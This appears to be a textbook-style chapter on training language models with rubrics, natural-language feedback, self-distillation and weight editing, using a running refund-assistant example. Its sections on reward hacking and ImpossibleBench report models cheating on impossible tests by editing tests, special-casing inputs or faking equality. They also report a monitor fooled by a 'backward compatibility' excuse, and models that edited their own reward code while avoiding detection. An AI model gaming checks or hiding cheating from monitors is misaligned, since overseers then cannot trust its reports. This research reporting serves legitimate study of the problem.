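### Tests and rubrics

A unit test is a small program that checks the model's code by running it on a known input and comparing the output with the expected one. The reward can be 1 when every test passes and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to read the code to score it.

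Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended the idea to medicine and science with rubrics, lists of criteria written for each question. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. A set of tests that must all pass is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

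The weights in a rubric matter. Suppose the rubric for the refund question gives 1.0 for the right deadline, 0.7 for explaining when the period starts and 0.3 for a link to the form. An answer with only the right deadline earns half the total weight, so it scores 0.5. An answer that wrongly says "60" but includes the explanation and the link gets the same score. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums like this are brittle. They got better results by showing the judge the rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10.

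They used this second method to train a seven-billion-weight model on 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. They then tested the model on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Source of feedback in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
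| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues describe even the weakest rubric as significantly better than a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Rubrics based on a reference answer have a clearer advantage. Since the test also uses rubrics, it may favour models trained to satisfy them. But the method also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's score alone.

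Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The shop's test for "30 days" would also pass this answer: "You have 60 days to return it, and your money arrives within 30 days." Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.70 for a plain "60 days", 0.20 for the right answer and 0.10 for this misleading one. The last two both get a reward of 1, so the best policy keeps their original 2:1 ratio. With $\beta=0.1$, nearly every answer passes the test, but a third of customers still get the wrong deadline. If the misleading answer had started out more likely than the right one, it would have stayed more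 likely.

Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, two of the many names listed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured it by grading the same answers with the training judge and three stronger models. At regular intervals, they calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

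The two judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judges accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted text that was on topic but made a different claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in almost the same proportions. Splitting a two-part requirement such as "states the deadline and when it starts" into two criteria should therefore help even with a good judge.

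But a better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger training judge, strong models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the required points, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded answers for including something, so adding claims raised the score even if some of them were false.

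Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check it. On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. To counter this, they leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the score. The judge scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

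Dropping about half the criteria raised the largest model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout, so stopping earlier would have helped more. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together improved the results further.

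Knowing when to stop training normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a measure that doesn't need one. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the answers' probability falls when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores, while the training reward continued to rise.

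Other proposals change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults and repairs them before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the weights move only in directions seen in a run without hacking. In mathematics, this delayed the use of shortcuts.

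### Tests that only cheating can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might expect 3 from a function that should return 2. The models were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so any model that passed must have cheated.

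GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

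Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as recognising a test's input and returning the value needed to pass. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text, which passed two contradictory tests.

The study didn't examine how the models had acquired this behaviour, but a faulty test in training could easily teach it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an impossible task. In nine it stops and reports the fault, and in one it cheats and passes. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.1, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of 0.9 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.1. Training then makes cheating more likely and honest reports less likely.

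Such a habit can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it, much as training on insecure code affected answers about other subjects. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Denison and others, in which models trained in simple environments with exploitable rewards went on to exploit rewards in more complex environments. Some altered their own reward function and training code, and took steps to avoid detection.

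Clearer instructions reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench, but not reliably. On programming problems with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the same instruction. On the larger software tasks, strict wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting models end the task by asking for human help worked better for some of them. GPT-5's cheating rate on those software tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but worsened results on the ordinary benchmark. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code that recognised the tests.

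Zhong and colleagues also had Claude models look for cheating in the records of each attempt. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the software tasks. One missed a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting it was supposed to replace, because the model described this as "backward compatibility". Adding such a monitor's verdict to the reward would risk training the model to write more convincing excuses.

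## Feedback written in ordinary language

A customer can correct an answer by writing "That was the old deadline. It's 30 days now," without stating a rule exact enough for a program to apply. A loss function can't use a sentence directly, so a language model has to interpret the comment first. Developers can then use the result to rewrite the answer, to adjust the probability of every token in it, or to train a judge model that scores later answers. All three methods depend on the model to interpret the comment correctly and identify which other questions it applies to.

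### Rewriting the answer

JUICER trained a separate model to rewrite bad replies with the help of users' complaints. A large pretrained model can do this without special training, because it can follow an instruction to revise a text. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used this ability to improve summaries of Reddit posts:

1. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarises a post, and a person writes a comment on the summary.
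2. The model sees the post, the summary and the comment, and writes 20 revised summaries.
3. A program represents the comment and each revision as lists of numbers and keeps the revision whose numbers are closest to the comment's.
4. GPT-3 trains on the post paired with that revision.

The comment doesn't appear in the final training example, so GPT-3 has to learn to write the better summary without it. For the refund assistant, the example would be the customer's question and an answer containing "30".

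GPT-3 trained on summaries that InstructGPT had revised using only 100 comments. Human evaluators then preferred GPT-3's summaries to ones written by Reddit users 51% of the time, up from 19% before training. But GPT-3 reached 44% when it trained on InstructGPT's first drafts, so most of the gain came from imitating InstructGPT rather than from the comments. In a direct comparison, the model trained on revisions beat the one trained on first drafts 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, so the difference could well be chance.

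There is better evidence that the comments improved the revisions themselves. Evaluators preferred the selected revisions to the first drafts 67% of the time, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. At least one point from the comment appeared in 72% of the selected revisions, but in only 15% of revisions written without the comment.

Model size mattered a great deal at the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, produced exactly the right text 38.5% of the time when asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. A version with about 6.7 billion weights did so 8.7% of the time. Small models have since improved, as Qwen3-8B's repairs of planted errors showed.

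A year later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) repeated the work with up to 5,000 posts and paid annotators. Each annotator commented on the most important fault in one summary, chose between two others and wrote an ideal summary. At every dataset size, training on the revisions worked at least as well as training on the annotators' own summaries. The best results came from combining comments with comparisons. The team trained one model on the revisions and a reward model on the comparisons, then used the reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries. Evaluators preferred these to the annotators' summaries 50.8% of the time.

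The larger study also exposed a weakness in the selection step. When many people had written the comments, the revision closest to the comment was no better than one chosen at random (it won 48.3% of the time). This isn't surprising, since a comment such as "too formal" doesn't resemble an informal summary. The team instead asked the model whether each revision incorporated the comment and kept the one with the highest probability of "Yes", which beat a random revision 56% of the time. Keeping the longest revision did better still, at 65%, which suggests either that the longer summaries covered more of the post or that the evaluators favoured length.

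Scheurer and colleagues also derived the method from an ideal distribution in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its quality. To imitate this distribution, the loss on each revision $y_i$ should be

$$L=-\sum_i\frac{e^{R(y_i)/\beta}}{q(y_i)}\ln p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the whole process of drafting, commenting and revising would produce $y_i$. Nobody can compute $q$, because it is a sum over every possible draft and comment, so they treat it as constant. That leaves reward-weighted regression, and as $\beta$ approaches zero only the best revision counts.

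In this view, a comment helps the model generate better answers to choose from. The refund assistant outputs the correct answer, "30", with probability 0.20, so five ordinary samples include it at least once 67% of the time. If that probability rises to 0.93 when the customer's comment is provided, five revisions will almost certainly include it.

When the task is to write code, a program can select which revisions to train on. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), Angelica Chen and others kept only revised programs that passed unit tests. Training a 6.1-billion-weight model on them increased the share of problems it solved at the first attempt by 10 percentage points, a larger gain than from training on programs that people had repaired.

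### A signal for every token

Training on a rewritten answer teaches the model nothing directly about the answer that drew the comment. Self-distillation uses the original answer instead. A program runs the model over that answer twice, once with the comment in the prompt and once without, and compares the probabilities. If $o$ is the comment, token $y_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

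Training applies these advantages as reinforcement learning does, but to each token separately. The table shows the advantages for two possible comments on the refund answer.

| Token | No comment | "It's 30 days now" | Advantage | "That's wrong" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 | 0.050 | −2.64 |
| "30" | 0.20 | 0.93 | +1.54 | 0.633 | +1.15 |
| "90" | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.61 | 0.317 | +1.15 |

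Both comments lower the probability of "60" equally. But "That's wrong" doesn't distinguish "30" from "90", so after training on it the assistant would say "90" almost a third of the time. Words such as "Refunds are available within" would keep nearly the same probability with either comment and get advantages close to zero, so nobody has to mark the faulty word.

On average, this is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the model without the comment to the model with it, holding the latter's probabilities fixed during each step. With the more informative comment, one step of size 1 on the scores changes the probabilities of "60", "30" and "90" to 0.43, 0.45 and 0.12.

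Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this method to 14,000 real conversations, treating about 50,000 user messages in them as comments. Besides the results mentioned earlier, the table includes two checks, one using a random sample of conversations and the other using ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Hard prompts | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
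| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 14.0 | 83.9 |
| Selected conversations | 51.9 | 15.5 | 85.0 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 13.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 9.0 | 81.9 |
| Selected conversations | 46.1 | 7.8 | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the logged answers | 18.9 | 3.1 | 73.2 |

The selected conversations came from the roughly 3% of a larger collection that contained signs of feedback, such as complaints or requests for changes. Random conversations helped less and hurt performance on hard prompts, though only slightly for unscreened data. The last row shows that the gains didn't come from imitating the logged answers, many of which older and weaker models had written. The drop on hard prompts for Qwen3-4B suggests that a smaller model may not interpret users' messages reliably enough, even when its general scores improve.

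The researchers also looked at individual tokens. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. When the next message was an unrelated arithmetic problem, the advantages were close to zero. These examples are illustrative, but they help explain why conversations without feedback did little harm.

### Critiques in reinforcement learning

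Conversations like these rarely come with a way to check the answer. When a check is available, developers can use it alongside a written critique. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model with eight billion weights attempt a task, read a critique and try again. They wanted to improve the first attempt, since users don't normally supply a critique before they get an answer.

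Their version of self-distillation trains the model to give the revised answer without seeing the critique. Each revised answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of ten first attempts at the refund question are right, and all ten are right after a critique. Each revised answer then has an advantage of 0.8. Subtracting the average reward of the revised answers instead would make every advantage zero, and the model would learn nothing from critiques that had worked every time.

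The revised answers come from a model that could see the critique, so an exact calculation would also multiply each advantage by the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all tokens, which makes it unstable. If each of 100 tokens were 10% less likely without the critique, the ratio would be about 0.00003. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the ratio out, although this biases the gradient somewhat.

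They also tried training the model to predict the critique, which gives it a whole passage to learn from even when an attempt fails. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. On the logic puzzles in the table, the untrained model succeeded 5.8% of the time, so about 62% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The scores below are for first attempts without a critique.

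| Task | Before | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, critique and second attempt | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (scored from 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

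Adding a critique and a second attempt to GRPO usually did little to improve the first attempt, because the model could learn to rely on the critique. Both new methods did better on every task in the table, though by only a few points in mathematics. The content of the critiques mattered, since self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced each one with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. But the critiques came from a 235-billion-weight model, so some of the improvement may reflect knowledge that the smaller model got from its critic, and a customer's short complaint would probably help less.

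Predicting feedback also helps when no reward is available. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulated customer service and in tasks across several apps. The feedback consisted of tool outputs and the results of running code, not human comments. With Qwen3-8B, adding feedback prediction to self-distillation raised the success rate by 6.4 percentage points in customer service and 10.71 points on the app tasks. The combination beat GRPO, which used rewards, by 4.1 and 3.57 points, while self-distillation alone did worse than GRPO on both tests.

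### What a useful critique contains

Self-distillation compares two sets of probabilities for the same answer, so any context that changes how the model words its answer affects training, even if the original wording was fine. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on difficult mathematics problems. One version of the training put a complete reference solution in the context. Another used a critique in which a larger model copied the attempt's correct steps word for word and rewrote the first wrong one.

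| Training | Correct attempts | Problems where the most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward only | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Self-distillation with a reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Self-distillation with a step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% |

With the critique, the model scored 16.11 points higher than with GRPO and 5.27 higher than with self-distillation from a reference solution. In the examples the researchers examined, the reference solution produced negative advantages throughout an attempt, even a fully correct one, because the attempt and the solution differed in notation and phrasing. The critique produced strongly negative advantages near the error and positive ones on the correct steps before it.

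Even when the critic praised a step, the step's tokens tended to get negative advantages if the critic wrote "This step is correct" without copying it. Copying the step makes its wording likely to appear again, which general praise doesn't do. This is another reason to prefer minimal edits to complete rewrites.

The figures call for some caution because the test was small, with only 30 problems and 12 attempts at each. The 5.27-point advantage amounts to 19 more correct attempts out of 360. The researchers also used the test problems to choose each method's best checkpoint, separately for each measure. The critic saw the reference solution, although the model being trained did not. The token-level analysis gives a plausible reason for the result, but the gap might be different on a larger test.

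### Training the judge

A comment on one answer can also improve the judge that evaluates many later answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied tasks that an expert can judge but a program can't check. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique of a story before scoring it out of 100. Another copy of Qwen3-8B did the routine judging.

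Training alternates between the story-writing model and the everyday judge. The model first trains against the judge for several hundred steps. The expert then critiques a sample of the model's latest stories, and the judge trains to reproduce those critiques and scores. This lets the judge adapt as the stories change, which a reward model trained once can't do.

Ye and Benton first trained the writer directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points but required a great many expert judgements. They then measured the success of methods that needed fewer judgements by how much of this gain each achieved.

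| Everyday judge | Share of the gain | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 8% | A few, to decide when to stop |
| Given rubrics based on the critiques | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Trained on fewer critiques | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Trained on more critiques | 100% | 3 times fewer |

A judge trained only on the expert's scores did much worse, even with as much data as the judge in the last row. The writer began to exploit its errors within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained only on the written critiques did about as well as one trained on both. Scores alone may work less well because a score of 70 for a 1,000-word story doesn't show what the expert liked, so the judge can learn to reward something else that good stories happen to share.

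In another task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments. Training the judge on critiques achieved the whole gain with a tenth as many expert judgements, but rubrics achieved only about 35% of it, slightly less than the 39% from the untrained judge. The team ran each method only once or twice, and a language model stood in for the expert throughout. Even the smallest version of the story experiment started with 3,000 critiques, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each.

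People might be able to correct a judge with much less work if they could see what it had learned. If a reviewer prefers an answer that says "30", is shorter and sounds friendlier, her choice doesn't show which difference mattered. The system in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) looks for such differences, describes them in ordinary language and lets people correct its guesses.

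The researchers tested the system on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. A language model first identified ten features that might explain people's choices, such as a film's emotional depth or humour. Each person then made 20 choices. Some also saw statements about what the system had inferred from each choice, and could delete them or change a level such as "like" to "indifferent". The system gives each feature a weight, and chooses the list of weights $w$ that minimises

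$$-\sum_t\ln P(\text{choice }t\mid w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w-\bar w\|^2$$

Here $\bar w$ contains the weights implied by the person's corrections. The first term fits her choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards $\bar w$.

Using the ten features instead of ten random directions raised accuracy on unseen choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Changing levels added another 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Confirming or deleting statements added 4.5 points for dilemmas, but for films accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which was not significant. Corrections helped most when a person had made only a few choices.

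In the film study, participants clearly preferred the profile based on their deletions to the one based on choices alone, although it predicted their choices no better. Asking people whether a system has understood them may therefore be misleading. Participants also selected from prepared statements, so the study does not show how well the system would handle comments in their own words.

### Where a comment applies

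The comment "It's 30 days now" should change the assistant's answers about refunds but not those about exchanges, which have a 60-day deadline. The customer doesn't say that her comment applies only to refunds, and she may not know it. If the assistant has the comment in its prompt and applies it to exchanges too, self-distillation will train the same mistake into its weights.

*RLVF: Learning from Verbal Feedback without Overgeneralization* (Moritz Stephan and others, 2024) studies feedback that should apply only in some situations, such as an instruction not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss. When such instructions were put in the prompt, models also applied them where they weren't relevant. The paper's method, C3PO, has a language model generate prompts to which the feedback applies and others to which it doesn't. It then trains the model to prefer revised answers on the relevant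 prompts, using a DPO loss, and to stay close to its original answers on the rest. Models trained this way followed the feedback about as well as prompted models did, and overgeneralised 30% less.

The refund assistant could use the same approach by training on new refund answers and its old exchange answers together. But a person or a model still has to identify that exchanges have a different deadline. If the model that generates the prompts includes exchanges among those the feedback applies to, training with C3PO will reinforce the error more thoroughly than the single comment would have.

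An earlier method separates the decision about relevance from the change to the answer. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022), Shikhar Murty and others corrected classifiers with statements such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". One part of the system estimates the probability $g$ that a statement applies to an input, and another predicts the answer if it does. The final prediction is

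$$p(y)=g\,p_{\text{patched}}(y)+(1-g)\,p_{\text{original}}(y)$$

Suppose the refund assistant correctly answers "60" to a question about exchanges with probability 0.90, but with probability 0.05 if it applies the customer's comment. The final probability is 0.815 with $g=0.1$ and 0.22 with $g=0.8$. A developer can inspect $g$ on a set of exchange questions and catch a value that is too high before any customer sees the wrong answer. Finding the mistake is harder after training has mixed the comment into the weights.

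Between one and seven statements improved a sentiment classifier's accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on different groups of reviews. Ordinary fine-tuning could need as many as 100 labelled examples to match that improvement. The task was much simpler than open-ended conversation, where a comment may apply to only part of an answer.

Comments can also suit one person but nobody else. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, the user preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's over 85% of the time. When they reversed the user's taste after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Such training is useful for a personal assistant, but in a model shared by many customers it would impose one person's taste on all of them.

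### When comments make a model worse

Even an accurate, relevant comment can teach a bad habit. A model that can see the solution to a problem doesn't need to express doubt or check its work. Suppose it begins a sentence with "Wait" 30% of the time without the solution and 3% of the time with it. The advantage of "Wait" is then −2.30, almost as strongly negative as that of the wrong deadline. Training would discourage the model from checking its work on problems where it can't see the solution. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes an analysis in which a context rich in information suppressed expressions of uncertainty, and performance improved on familiar tasks but got worse on unfamiliar ones.

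The model may also be unable to use the comment. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues argue in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) that noisy or misunderstood critiques can make self-distillation counterproductive. They also expect learning to stall as the model improves, because the version that sees the critique isn't trained to interpret subtler criticism.

The proposed remedy is to also train the version of the model that sees the critique. Training raises the probability this version gives to successful attempts and lowers the probability it gives to failed ones. The model without the critique then learns from this improved version. The method did better than ordinary self-distillation and reinforcement learning on coding and scientific reasoning. But on difficult mathematics, and with models that had only been pretrained, reinforcement learning with a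 simple right-or-wrong reward still worked best. Self-distillation often collapses in these settings, and the new method delayed the collapse without fully preventing it. The method also needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded, which is often missing when users comment on ordinary conversations.

Without such a check, a false comment can do as much harm as a true one does good. Suppose the corrected refund assistant answers "30" with probability 0.90, and a customer replies, "No, it's 90 days." With that comment in context, the probability of "30" might fall to 0.05. The advantage of "30" is then −2.89, so training penalizes the right answer more than it originally penalized the wrong one.

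Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish helpful feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They show that, under idealised assumptions, it raises the reward of whoever is talking to the model, including a user who wants flattery or dangerous instructions. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message, to guide how the model interprets that message. The shop could similarly put its current refund policy next to each comment, which would give the assistant a reason to reject the claim about 90 days. These experiments don't test either safeguard against users who deliberately try to get around it.

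## Editing stored facts directly in the weights

When an assistant has one fact wrong, such as answering "60" instead of "30", an engineer can try to find the weights that produce the wrong answer and change them to produce the right one. This is called model editing, and it aims to correct one fact without changing anything else in the model. Zelikman classes it as a parameter-space update from observation-level feedback and says it attracts interest because retraining a large model for every mistake is expensive.

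### Three tests of an edit

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "refund", "deadline" and "60 days". An edit replaces the object, and three tests show whether it worked:

- Success: the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit.
- Generalisation: it also gives the new answer when the question has different wording.
- Specificity: its answers about other subjects stay the same.

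Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built the CounterFact dataset for these tests in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Its edits are false, such as moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, so a model is unlikely to give the new answer before the edit. The specificity questions are about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

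The success test is weak because an edit passes if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. If an edit left the refund assistant with probabilities of 0.31 for the new answer, "30", 0.30 for the old answer, "60", and 0.39 for "90", it would pass, although the most likely answer would still be wrong.

### How ROME rewrites one fact

A typical language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward module then processes each token separately. The feed-forward module ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix $W$.

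To find out which of these modules recall facts, Meng and colleagues ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the prompt normally. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which usually made the model get the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one piece of the recorded activity. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward modules contributed up to 6.6 points at that token, and attention only 1.6. The team concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name.

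Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats $W$ as a store that returns a value $v=Wk$ for each key $k$. It has three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ for the subject. This is the input to $W$ at the subject's last token, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty keeps the model's completions of "[subject] is a" close to the original ones.
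3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$C$ records which keys are common, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$W'k-Wk=(v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

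Suppose the keys have only two numbers, and $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, so the output equals the key. The key for "refund" is (1, 0), and the value that makes the assistant say "30" is (1, 1). Then $\Lambda$ is (0, 1), and the new matrix is

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If "opening hours" has the key (0, 1), its output doesn't change. But if "exchange" has the key (0.8, 0.6), its output moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 1.4). This shift is 80% of the one that made the assistant say "30" for refunds, so the assistant may now give the wrong deadline for exchanges. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same error.

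ROME uses the matrix $C$ to limit how much an edit changes the outputs for common keys. Suppose $C$ is estimated from a sample that contains "refund" and "opening hours" once each and "exchange" ten times. The table compares the outputs after the edit.

| Key | Before | After, $C$ = identity | After, "exchange" common |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| "exchange" (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.77) |
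| "opening hours" (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −0.04) |

The output for "exchange" now changes much less, but the edit does most of its damage to a rarer key, "opening hours", whose output almost disappears.

Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 single edits on GPT-2 XL. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move, and MEND uses a second, trained network to make edits. The table gives the percentage of questions that passed each test.

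| Method | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well on all three. In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model edited with MEND then also gave medicine as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, whereas the one edited with ROME didn't. But 15 volunteers found text from models edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from models with constrained fine-tuning. ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't teach it to name the Space Needle when asked about landmarks in Paris, which would take a second edit.

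### Editing many facts

ROME changes one fact at a time, so a later edit can partly undo an earlier one. In the two-number example with $C$ as the identity, suppose the shop notices the error about exchanges and makes a second edit to restore their output to (0.8, 0.6). This moves the output for "refund" from (1, 1) to (1, 0.36), which removes 64% of the first correction.

MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), calculates many edits together. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the new values as the columns of $V_1$, the change to one matrix is

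$$\Delta=(V_1-WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error on new and old facts. In the refund example, if $C$ is the identity, MEMIT would move the output for "refund" only halfway, to (1, 0.5), and the output for "exchange" to (0.8, 1.0). The weight on $C$ sets how strongly MEMIT protects old facts.

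MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In the settings listed in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), it changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Making 10,000 edits takes about nine hours, or roughly three seconds each.

MEND, which Mitchell and others published in 2021, trains a second network to turn the gradient from one correction into an update that changes the answer with fewer side effects. A gradient can have millions of entries, but for a single token it is the product of two vectors, so the network can work with those instead. For a matrix with 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, the two vectors contain 8,000 numbers in total, compared with about ten million in the full gradient. The results depend heavily on how the network is trained. When Meng and colleagues trained MEND on CounterFact edits, generalisation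 rose from 65.4% to 97.0%, but specificity fell from 37.9% to 5.5%.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove side effects by limiting the directions in which an edit can change the matrix. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of facts to preserve, they construct a matrix $P$ for which $PK_0=0$. They then apply only changes of the form $\Delta P$, so that

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

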